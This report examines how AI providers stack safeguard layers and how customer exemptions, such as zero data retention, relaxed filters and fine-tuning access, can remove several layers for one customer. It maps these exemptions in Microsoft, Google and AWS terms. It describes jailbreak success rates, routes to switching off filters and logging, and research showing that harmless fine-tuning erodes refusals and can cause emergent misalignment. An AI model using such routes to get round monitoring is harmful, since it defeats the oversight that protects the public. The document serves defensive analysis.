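# Customer exemptions that remove several AI safeguards at once

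## Safeguard layers and the customers exempted from them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their largest AI models on servers that they or a cloud platform control. Customers send prompts to these hosted models over the internet. Because every prompt and answer passes through those servers, the provider can add measures that stop or reveal misuse, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Each measure is called a safeguard layer, and providers use several at once because each lets some misuse through.

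Providers also relax safeguards for customers they trust. A security company may get a version of the model that will work on real attacks. A provider may promise a bank that it won't keep any of the bank's prompts. There are usually good reasons for these exemptions, but one customer can receive several. An impostor whom the provider approves by mistake, or a thief with that customer's password, then faces very few of the safeguards that would stop anyone else.

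### One harmful request, from login to suspension

Suppose someone wants to break into a company's network and asks a hosted model to write code that exploits a flaw in the company's remote-access software.

Account checks are the provider's first safeguard, establishing who the customer is before any prompt is sent. For ordinary use they may require little more than an email address and a payment card, but for sensitive access they go further. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals more latitude, must identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. Account checks are the only layer that assesses the person, so they can turn away a known criminal whose prompts would all have looked legitimate. They offer no protection once an approved customer starts sending prompts.

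The request then reaches the model, which has been through refusal training to make it decline harmful requests. This training covers a broad range of harms, while the classifiers in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), an account of the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cover only a small number of subjects. For many other kinds of harm, the model's own refusal may be the only barrier that acts at the moment of the request. But people can overcome refusals with a jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that gets round safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a field. In May 2025, Anthropic noted that many publicly known universal jailbreaks could defeat the refusals of most models then in use.

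A real-time classifier is a separate model that checks prompts and answers as they pass and can block them. Cloud platforms often call it a content filter or guardrail. It can act on a prompt before the main model answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced two versions of one model, a less capable model takes over when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the version for general use. This happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

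Because the classifier is separate, wording that gets past the main model's safeguards may not get past the classifier. The provider can also retrain it without changing the main model. In one test, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of reported jailbreaks and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying one could take days. The retraining also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

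A classifier also checks the answer. The intruder may disguise the request as a puzzle, or split it into innocent pieces, so that the prompt contains nothing to flag. But a useful answer must still contain working exploit code, which the classifier can look for. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described an answer classifier that updates its score as the model produces each token (a word or a fragment of one). This lets the provider check an answer without making the customer wait until it is complete.

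Anthropic ran a public challenge on an early version of its classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of those four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The classifiers it later deployed were different and smaller, so these figures are only a rough guide to a live system. But they suggest that a serious attempt takes days and a great many prompts, so a provider that keeps records would have evidence of it.

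Stored-data monitoring is the later review of kept prompts and answers, by software or people, to find misuse spread over many requests or accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example that fits an intruder: one conversation concerns a weakness in a company's software, and a later one concerns remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither conversation proves much alone. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Later review can also use slower and stronger software, since no customer is waiting for it. Anthropic's 2024 plan outlined a small model that would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a larger one.

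The drawback is that the first harmful answer may already have gone out. Monitoring and classifiers therefore depend on each other more than a list of layers suggests. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. If nobody reviews a customer's traffic, the classifier still delays an attacker by the same 50 hours, but nobody is there to detect the attack during that time. Removing the monitoring therefore makes the classifier less effective too.

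The last layer is account suspension, which works only if another layer has detected something suspicious. An intruder can rewrite a blocked prompt in a minute, but suspension ends the whole series of attempts and sends the intruder back to the account check.

### Why providers grant exemptions

Each of these layers also hinders honest people. An exemption is a provider's decision to weaken or switch off a safeguard layer for a particular customer, project or user.

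A malware analyst takes hostile programs apart to learn how to stop them. The analyst's prompts are full of attack code, so a classifier has little to distinguish them from an attacker's. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the default safeguards on the company's general models block most cyber work, and that defenders need the same capabilities that attackers want. The classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and the analyst can apply for reduced blocking.

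A hospital's prompts contain patients' records, which its rules may forbid an outside supplier to keep. It therefore wants zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. This also leaves stored-data monitoring with nothing to review. Demand for ZDR is strong enough to change providers' policies. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable class of models. Axios reported that the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but thought it essential for catching attacks spread over several requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company changed course less than three months after the launch. OpenAI had meanwhile announced a system meant to monitor for misuse without keeping the prompts.

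Other customers need a model tuned to their own data, such as an insurer that wants claims sorted by its own rules. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the customer's examples. Refusal training works inside the model, so further training can weaken it even when the examples are harmless and nobody intends it. Anthropic says fine-tuning access may make safeguards harder to enforce, though such access may not look like an exemption on paper.

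These customers need different exemptions. The analyst needs answers that a classifier would block, but can often accept logging by the provider. The hospital cannot accept logging, and it has no use for attack code. Neither job is a reason to give one customer both exemptions. When a customer does receive both, it is usually because of how the provider grants exemptions.

### How exemptions come to travel together

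A privileged status is any standing with the provider that gives a customer exemptions or makes it eligible for them. Examples are a managed account, which has its own staff at the provider, a master agreement, which is a single contract that governs all dealings between the two companies, and approval for a special programme. Exemptions from different layers are correlated exemptions if customers who have one are more likely than others to have another because both depend on the same status or decision.

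Exemptions can be loosely linked by a shared gate, an eligibility condition that a customer must meet for several exemptions, even if each has its own application. If only managed accounts may apply for zero retention or weaker classifiers, a customer still has to request each separately, but both requests depend on the same earlier judgement that the customer deserves a managed account. Carry-over is a tighter link, in which an exemption granted for one purpose also applies to another model, programme or layer. Anthropic's verification programme, for instance, requires data retention by default but lets organisations that already have a retention exemption for certain models keep it inside the programme.

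When providers relax a safeguard, they usually require a compensating control, which is a measure added to make up for it, such as stricter logging or stronger login rules. Anthropic's 2024 plan used the term for the vetting of partners who need adjusted safeguards. For most customers, the account check is one layer among several, but for an exempt customer it also has to make up for the layers that were removed.

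### Defence in depth and common-cause failure

Stacking imperfect layers of protection is called defence in depth, and nuclear engineers have worked it out in most detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an expert group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, divides a plant's protection into five levels. Careful design prevents abnormal operation, control systems detect and correct it when it occurs, and dedicated safety systems take over if the control systems fail. The fourth level is the management of a severe accident, and the fifth is emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails, and the report calls their independence a key element of the scheme. It also includes a rule relevant to customer exemptions, that having several elements of protection does not justify running the plant without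 one of them, though a plant that is not producing power may make do with fewer. Anthropic borrowed the term for its own layers in 2024, but the comparison is limited because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can look for the customer with the fewest working layers.

Independence matters because of common-cause failure. An IAEA report on digital control systems defines it as the concurrent failure of two or more structures, systems or components because a single event triggers one systematic fault, or several causally related ones. For example, one flood can disable both a pump and its backup. The IAEA group singled out fires, floods and earthquakes because they can also start an accident while disabling the means of coping with it. Its remedies against fire include fire zones and physical separation between duplicate safety systems. Where independent levels are not feasible, as with the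 sudden rupture of a reactor vessel, it asked for extra precautions in materials, inspection and design margins.

### Outages, jailbreaks and exemptions

A hosted model can lose its layers in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes only one layer fails, as when the answer classifier goes down while the model keeps answering. Anthropic wrote that it would treat such an outage as somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak is available, but worse. Refusal training and monitoring still work during the outage, though, and engineers can find and repair the fault.

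A good enough jailbreak may also defeat several layers at once, getting past refusal training and the classifiers on both prompts and answers. To detect such jailbreaks, Anthropic relied on methods including stored-data monitoring and a bounty for outsiders who report them. It expected highly effective jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. An attacker has to find the technique or wait for someone else to publish it, and a single fix then protects every customer.

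From here on, this report considers the remaining case, in which a provider switches off several layers for one customer. The attacker needs no technique to get past those layers. The system is working as its owner configured it, so there is no fault to detect or patch. Anthropic counted an exploited exemption among its threats and described two ways it could happen. An attacker could win approval as a trusted customer or steals a real one's access key. Either event resembles the fire in the power plant, because the mistake that lets the attacker in also removes the safeguards that would limit the damage. The exposure is narrower than with a public jailbreak, because only customers the provider has examined receive exemptions, and the provider can withdraw them.

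Anthropic thought this threat unlikely overall, partly because it would keep monitoring what trusted customers do, watch for leaked keys and require the customers to meet security requirements. Under its policy, anything that replaced a reduced safeguard also had to provide equivalent assurance, and could include vetting, access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response. This is a reasonable case for relaxing the classifiers alone, but it is much weaker if the same customer also has zero data retention, which rules out log retention and removes the stored record on which much of the monitoring depends.

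A provider could adopt a one-layer limit, a proposed rule that no single customer status may remove more than one safeguard layer. The analyst could still have reduced blocking, and the hospital could still have zero retention. But a hospital with its own malware analysts might need both, and under this rule neither its managed account nor its master agreement could provide both.

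## Listing what each customer status removes

A provider cannot apply a one-layer limit until it knows how many safeguard layers each status removes, and it may not have that information in one place. The sales contract may determine whether the provider stores prompts, a web form who can turn off a content filter, and a billing rule may affect both. An exemption table collects these rules, with a row for each privileged status and a column for each safeguard layer. A provider can build the table from its internal records, and an outsider can build a rougher one from the published terms.

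### How to fill in an exemption table

The first row should cover the ordinary customer, who has no privileged status, and list which safeguard layers apply to that customer and which settings they can change without approval. Without this row, it is hard to tell an exemption from a default. For example, any customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, can make the content filters less strict, so a privileged customer who does the same isn't using an exemption.

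The next step is to list the statuses, including commercial ones that people rarely think of as security decisions, such as the type of contract, how the customer pays, whether it has an account manager, and whether it buys through a reseller. A payment arrangement is much easier to miss than approval for a special programme that was set up to relax a safeguard, but Google once let customers switch off content filters by changing how they paid.

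Each cell contains one of four words. "Unchanged" means the customer faces the same layer as an ordinary customer. "Weakened" means the layer still works but covers less, such as a filter that blocks only the most severe content. "Removed" means the layer no longer operates on this customer's traffic. "Replaced" means the provider uses a different measure for the same purpose.

Each entry, whether "removed" or "unchanged", needs a supporting clause and the date of that clause. For example, a hospital's zero-retention agreement may not mention real-time classifiers. The agreement probably leaves them in place, but writing "unchanged" on that basis would be a guess. The correct entry is "not stated" until the provider confirms whether the classifiers still apply.

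One status may need several rows, because providers often set stricter rules for their most capable models, and a single row would be wrong for some models.

### Four links between a status and its exemptions

Two safeguards marked "removed" in the same row may have been removed by a single signature or through two separate reviews. An impostor would have fewer checks to pass if one signature removed both, so the table needs another column showing how the status is linked to each exemption.

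Under an automatic grant, a customer who receives the status also receives the exemption without asking for it. An impostor who obtains the status therefore gets the exemption too, and nobody at the provider has another chance to refuse it.

With a shared gate, each separate request gives the provider another chance to notice something wrong, but an employee who reads one may trust whoever let the customer through it.

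When an exemption carries over to a newer model, the provider never decides whether it should apply there. Suppose a provider grants a hospital zero retention for summarising patients' records with an older model. If the exemption then carries over to a newer model that can write exploits, nobody has considered whether the original reasons still hold. Carry-over is easy to overlook because the rule may appear only in the newer model's terms, which the people who approved the hospital's exemption never saw.

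An independent grant has its own conditions and its own decision, and holding another exemption doesn't help the customer get it. An impostor who already has one exemption must deceive the provider again to get the second. Separate application forms don't make two grants independent if one employee approves both on the same evidence about the customer, because one convincing lie is then enough to get both.

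### Microsoft's two forms

Microsoft offers models from OpenAI and other developers on Azure, where its real-time filters are called Guardrails. Every customer can choose how severe content must be before Guardrails block it, but customers must submit a form and get approval to turn them partly or fully off. They need a separate form to change the abuse monitoring. Both forms are open only to customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme, and applicants must also meet further requirements.

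This is a shared gate. Managed status removes nothing by itself, so a table without a column for links would make it look harmless.

By default, Microsoft's system looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, usually by software. Microsoft stores the text only for review by people. Once Microsoft approves the monitoring form, it no longer stores the text or has employees read it, but it may still use software to check prompts and answers as they pass through the system. If those checks find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again.

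It is harder to list which safeguards a customer with both exemptions loses, because turning Guardrails off may also weaken the monitoring. As Microsoft described the system in 2025, the monitoring uses the content classifiers' results, such as how often they flag a customer's prompts and how severe the content is. If turning Guardrails off only stops the classifiers from blocking, the monitoring keeps its main signal. If it also stops them from scoring the traffic, the Guardrails form weakens two layers. Someone filling in the table should ask Microsoft which is the case and mark the cell "not stated" in the meantime.

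Microsoft adds that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off the monitoring. It does not name the models or give the criteria in its eligibility rules, which include no similar provision for Guardrails. These models will need their own row once Microsoft identifies them.

In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) describes a startup that handles sensitive material and had already loosened its filters as far as the ordinary settings allow. The filters still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, so the startup applied for modified Guardrails. Microsoft refused, giving the one-word reason "Unmanaged" and adding that it was not accepting applications for managed status. This is one customer's account, but the stated reason is unrelated to how the startup wanted to use the model. Account teams know their customers, which is a sensible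 reason to route sensitive requests through them. But this arrangement also means that a commercial decision about which customers get an account team determines who may apply for either exemption.

### Google's three groups of models

Under Google's terms as of late November 2026, the safeguards that a customer's status removes differ for each of three groups of models. The most important status is having a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which some customers have instead of the standard online terms.

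Google Cloud uses automated classifiers to look for abuse on ordinary models. If they detect something that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have employees assess them. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, without filling in a form or having their case reviewed.

Google's wording leaves the extent of the exemption unclear. Google lists only customers on the online terms as in scope, which could put master-agreement customers outside the whole process, but then concludes only that they are exempt from prompt logging. If the exemption covers only logging, a classifier can still flag a master-agreement customer, but Google has no logged prompts to review.

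One of Google's own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), is in its own group. The name suggests that it answers security questions other models would refuse, which is what the malware analyst wants. Google may log prompts and answers, and stores them in the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days. Software breaks the text into anonymised fragments and analyses patterns of use. For customers on the online terms, employees may also read prompts that the classifiers flag. Master-agreement customers are again exempt from this human review by default, which weakens the monitoring of their use.

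Google describes this arrangement as consistent with zero data retention (ZDR) standards, although logs exist for up to a month. The table should therefore record what the provider stores, where it is stored, and who may read it, rather than only a label such as "ZDR".

The third group, "Advanced AI", consists of partners' models. It includes every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google keeps logs of all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs, and Google's employees may assess whatever the tools flag.

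Before a project can use one of these models, someone with the authority to bind the customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, even if the customer already has a master agreement. The addendum applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions" and overrides the rest of the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict about Advanced AI. Earlier exemptions therefore do not carry over, so a bank that has used Gemini for years without prompt logging starts with full logging on Claude Fable.

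Some developers offer a ZDR approval for specific models. It exempts the approved project from the addendum, but the developer has to agree and Google does not guarantee access. As far as the published terms show, the approval is separate from the master agreement, which neither grants it nor makes a customer eligible for it.

Under Google's terms, ordinary use of recent Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet models falls outside the addendum. Full logging applies when a project uses them within Anthropic's cyber programme, which reduces blocking for security work. Reduced blocking therefore comes with more logging, unless the project also has a ZDR approval. With Argon, by contrast, a master-agreement customer can have both a permissive model and no human reviewer, so only automated analysis monitors its use. The master agreement accounts for only part of this, because these terms don't make access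 to Argon depend on it.

### Google's earlier billing rule

An older Google arrangement came closer to giving one status two exemptions. Customers could set a content filter to BLOCK_NONE, which stopped it from blocking answers. *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help*, a forum thread about an earlier model, quotes Google's documentation, which said customers could get access to this setting by applying to join an allowlist or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework* and *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings* include reports from developers who tried the setting without permission and received an error message that listed the same two routes.

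Invoiced billing also affected monitoring. The September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* limited prompt logging to customers on the standard terms who did not have an invoiced account, and the same rule was still in place in late October. Customers subject to logging could request an exemption by form. Choosing invoiced billing could therefore give a company access to the filter setting and exempt it from prompt logging.

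A customer may have been able to get both through billing alone, but the evidence does not prove that the two rules were ever in force together. The filter rule comes from the period of Gemini 1.5, and the dated versions of the logging exemption are from September and October 2025. In October 2024, Google Cloud added the contract section that the logging is based on, so any overlap under that section must have come later.

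Both billing conditions have since disappeared from Google's documentation. By April 2026, prompt logging applied to customers on the online terms, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, which no longer mentioned invoices. The July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* still describes BLOCK_NONE as restricted but doesn't mention billing. It also lists a setting called OFF, which stops automated blocking too and is the default for all customers using Gemini 2.5 Flash or any later model. Customers cannot configure the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

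Because of this change, the table needs a row for the ordinary customer. On paper, a master agreement now affects only the monitoring of an ordinary Gemini model. But if the July default still applies, a customer with that agreement who leaves the settings alone has neither the configurable filters nor prompt logging. Invoiced billing could once remove both of these safeguards, but now only the loss of logging counts as an exemption. A provider that counts only what each status removes will miss the lack of filters, so the table should also show how many layers still work.

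The gap is smaller than it may sound. The configurable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexual content and a broad category of dangerous content, and nothing in their description suggests they include the specialised detection that Anthropic built for chemical and biological weapons. They also don't directly influence the model's behaviour, so turning them off leaves refusal training in place.

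### Amazon's rules for each model

Customers of Amazon Bedrock, the hosted-model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), choose a retention mode for an account or a project. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's developer in the mode called "none". Each model has a list of accepted modes, and Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require one that lets AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have people review them.

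If an ordinary customer chooses "none" and then calls Fable 5, Bedrock blocks the request rather than running it without monitoring. A customer is exempt only if AWS approves ZDR in coordination with the model's developer, and the model then accepts "none" for that account. AWS decides this separately for each account and model, so approval for one model does not carry over to another.

The exemptions vary by model developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood in early November 2026, AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and eligible customers may request full zero data retention (ZDR). For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic, and its employees may review what the classifiers flag. Customers eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme receive ZDR on these two models until 31 December 2026.

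That programme comes closer than anything else in these terms to a "replaced" cell. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that detects misuse while the records stay in cloud storage under the customer's control. Eligible customers get ZDR until the system is ready for them, so the correct entry for now is "removed", with a replacement planned. Once the temporary exemption ends, AWS intends to keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated detection, and the programme is meant to let customers supply their own storage and encryption keys.

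Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and that none changes the model's behaviour. The status therefore offers three changes, all to the same layer, so a rule limiting each status to one layer would allow it.

Older Claude models on Bedrock have the same problem as Google's filters. AWS does not retain data from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever mode the customer selects. A status that relaxed real-time classifiers for that model would remove only one layer, but the customer's use is already not covered by stored-data monitoring.

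### The completed table

These rows combine the three companies' terms, with separate rows where a status has different effects on different models.

| Status and models | Refusal training | Real-time classifier | Stored-data monitoring | Link | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: managed customer or eligible programme, no form approved | Not stated | Unchanged | Unchanged | Shared gate | Microsoft, eligibility rules |
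| Microsoft: Guardrails form approved | Not stated | Weakened or removed | Not stated | Shared gate | Microsoft, eligibility rules |
| Microsoft: monitoring form approved | Not stated | Unchanged | Removed; live automated review may continue | Shared gate | Microsoft, data handling |
| Google: master agreement, ordinary models | Not stated | Not stated | Removed | Automatic grant | Google Cloud, customers in scope |
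| Google: master agreement, Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | Not stated | Weakened; no human review | Automatic grant | Google Cloud, Frontier Models |
| Google: master agreement, Advanced AI | Not stated | Not stated | Unchanged | Carry-over blocked | Google Cloud, addendum 1(b) |
| Google: project with ZDR approval, Advanced AI | Not stated | Not stated | Removed | Independent grant | Google Cloud, customer opt-out |
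| AWS: ZDR approval, OpenAI models | Not stated | Not stated | Removed | Independent grant | AWS, model-specific rules |
| AWS: eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Fable 5 and 5.1, to 31 December 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Removed | Automatic grant | AWS, model-specific rules |
| AWS: the same customers afterwards | Unchanged | Not stated | Replaced (planned) | Shared gate | AWS; Help Net Security |

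No status in the table automatically removes two layers. Microsoft's managed status comes closest because it makes a customer eligible to have two removed, but someone must still approve each form. This finding is tentative because many cells are marked "not stated". Platform terms deal mostly with data, and a customer is more likely to avoid refusal training by using a permissive model or fine-tuning than through a contract clause.

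### What published terms leave out

Terms state who is eligible for an exemption, but not how many customers have one or how many have two. It's impossible to tell from Microsoft's two forms whether nearly all or hardly any of the customers that turn Guardrails off also turn monitoring off, and only Microsoft could count them.

A customer can check its own status. On Azure, the ContentLogging property appears with the value "false" once Microsoft has turned off data storage for abuse monitoring. On Bedrock, a customer can look up which retention modes a model accepts for its account. These checks confirm an entry in the list only for the customer that runs them.

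The signed contract may also differ from the public page. Google exempts master-agreement customers from the logging "by default", so an agreement could restore it. Google's product documentation gives a 30-day storage limit for Advanced AI, while its addendum, dated May 2026, allows up to 60 days. Both can be accurate if Google stores the data for only half the time the contract permits. The table should give the contractual limit and note the stated practice beside it.

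When a partner resells Advanced AI to customers who are not covered by Google's own terms, Google's addendum requires the partner to impose equivalent obligations on them and give Google enforceable rights against them. These terms would be in the partner's contract with the customer, which outsiders normally can't see, so they normally can't check whether a particular partner has complied.

Many of the clauses also permit monitoring without requiring it. Google "may" log prompts on ordinary models, and Microsoft "may" continue automated review after it stops storing text. An "unchanged" cell means the provider has kept its right to monitor, but it isn't evidence that the provider does so.

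Finally, a table goes out of date quickly. In August 2026 Google Cloud had two groups of models, offered customers on the online terms a form to opt out of prompt logging for ordinary models, and did not support Anthropic's cyber programme. By late November it had added the group for Argon, removed the form from the page, and begun supporting the cyber programme with full logging. Amazon's terms changed too. When Fable 5 launched in June, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November AWS kept the data itself and shared none of it with Anthropic, so a table from the summer would have named the wrong company as the reviewer.

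## What fine-tuning access removes

An insurer that fine-tunes a hosted model on 5,000 sorted claims may end up with a model that answers requests the original refused, even though nobody requested or approved that change.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

A model's answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning makes the customer's chosen answers more probable by changing the same weights that refusal training set. The usual method minimises −log p(answer | prompt), averaged over the customer's examples. If the examples contain no refusals, this average does not rise when the model stops refusing, so the training does not preserve the model's earlier refusals.

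In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues traced the change inside open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At each layer, they compared the score of the top-scoring word that begins a refusal with that of the top-scoring word that begins a compliant answer. In a model with extra refusal training, the refusal words scored higher by the last layers. After they fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, the refusal words' scores still rose through the layers, but the compliant words' scores rose earlier and further.

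Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal words' lead. The tuned model apparently still contained the information that a request was harmful, but this no longer determined the answer. That would explain why repair needed so few safety examples. Ten brought harmful answers back to zero after tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000.

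### How much a customer can lose

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass on each of two public collections of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, as stand-ins for a customer's examples. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to harmful instructions from 1 to 5. The share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the share rose from below 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly.

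Fine-tuning weakened safeguards consistently more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 19.7%. Using 1,000 examples did not lower it further, and the rate stayed above its level before fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment on newer models and varied the training method. Full tuning can change every weight, while LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, changes only a small set of added weights. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer.

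| Model and method | Before tuning | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, full tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The training that produced the 75.4% figure also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and a customer would probably notice such a large drop. The result from LoRA with 5,000 examples may be more worrying, because Llama's MMLU score fell only to 65.3% while unsafe answers rose to 44.8%, and a customer could easily be pleased with that model. Both models are small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones are as fragile.

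A hospital could face the same problem. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing such damage, describes a clinical assistant built by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to explain how to make illegal substances. Selectively merging its weights with the original model's took under five seconds and restored most of the lost refusals, with little effect on medical accuracy.

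Tuning a model on medical data doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Three families had become less safe, while UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original. The fact that a customer tuned a model on medical data is therefore weak evidence of how its refusals changed.

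### Emergent misalignment

Bad training examples can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model tuned on one narrow task starts to behave harmfully on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. When they asked the tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as advising a user who was fed up with their husband to hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while a tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

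The researchers had selected those eight questions, and on a broader set of 48 the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). That paper traces the effect to a persona already in the model before tuning. Blocking the persona during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untuned model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

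The effect depends on the apparent intention behind the examples. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a reason such as teaching. A security firm that tunes a model on labelled exploits may therefore run less risk than a software company that tunes one on its own old code without noticing the security holes. Even so, the software company's code would presumably include plenty of sound work, unlike the data in the experiment.

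Models tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but models that Betley and colleagues tuned to comply with such requests did not show the wider misbehaviour. A provider that tests only for refusals could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous advice to people who asked for nothing harmful.

A single overall score has a similar weakness. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models, each tuned on 13 data sets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. For all but one of the data sets, the researchers also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment.

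That is reassuring for a customer with sound data, but it seems to conflict with the collapse in Guo's experiments. Training intensity may partly explain the difference. Domingues and colleagues made one pass through the data, while Guo and colleagues' full tuning used five passes and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) five times as high. Qi and colleagues had found that higher learning rates generally did more damage.

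### Why tuning differs from switching off a filter

A weakened content filter is a setting, so the provider can look up which customers have it and turn the filter back on. Those customers' next prompts then go through the same check as anyone else's. Fine-tuning, however, changes the model's weights, and those changes remain after the provider withdraws the customer's permission to fine-tune. Withdrawing permission only prevents new versions, so the provider must also repair the existing ones or take them out of service.

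The change also affects everyone who uses the tuned version, including people who don't know it was tuned. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a developer who customises a model for a school app without realising that the process also weakens its safeguards, leaving pupils with a less safe model. The paper recommends warning customers that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

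Finally, the provider's records show that a training job ran, but not how it changed the model's refusals. Only testing the tuned version can show that, and the results may be inconsistent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the tuning setup. If one version passes a safety test, that is therefore weak evidence that the next version will, even if the customer changes very little.

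If a customer is allowed to fine-tune a model, the exemption table should list refusal training as "not stated" until the provider has tested the tuned version. Listing it as "removed" for every tuned model would penalise customers whose models still refuse as often as the original, and the clinical assistant shows how wrong "unchanged" could be. The provider can give the original and the tuned version the same harmful requests, several times each, and enter "weakened" if the tuned version refuses clearly less often.

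### Azure's two checks

In 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described two checks that Azure makes on every fine-tuning job. Before training, Azure scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message listing the categories. After training, Azure simulates conversations with the tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content in those categories. The customer cannot deploy a model that exceeds the acceptable rate, and Azure keeps only a record of whether the model passed.

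The scan of the examples can stop someone who uploads openly violent text, but it can do little about ordinary data that happens to weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that such examples contain nothing for a filter to flag. Selecting the data more carefully reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that should have interfered least with refusals, it still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 76.2% for a random selection.

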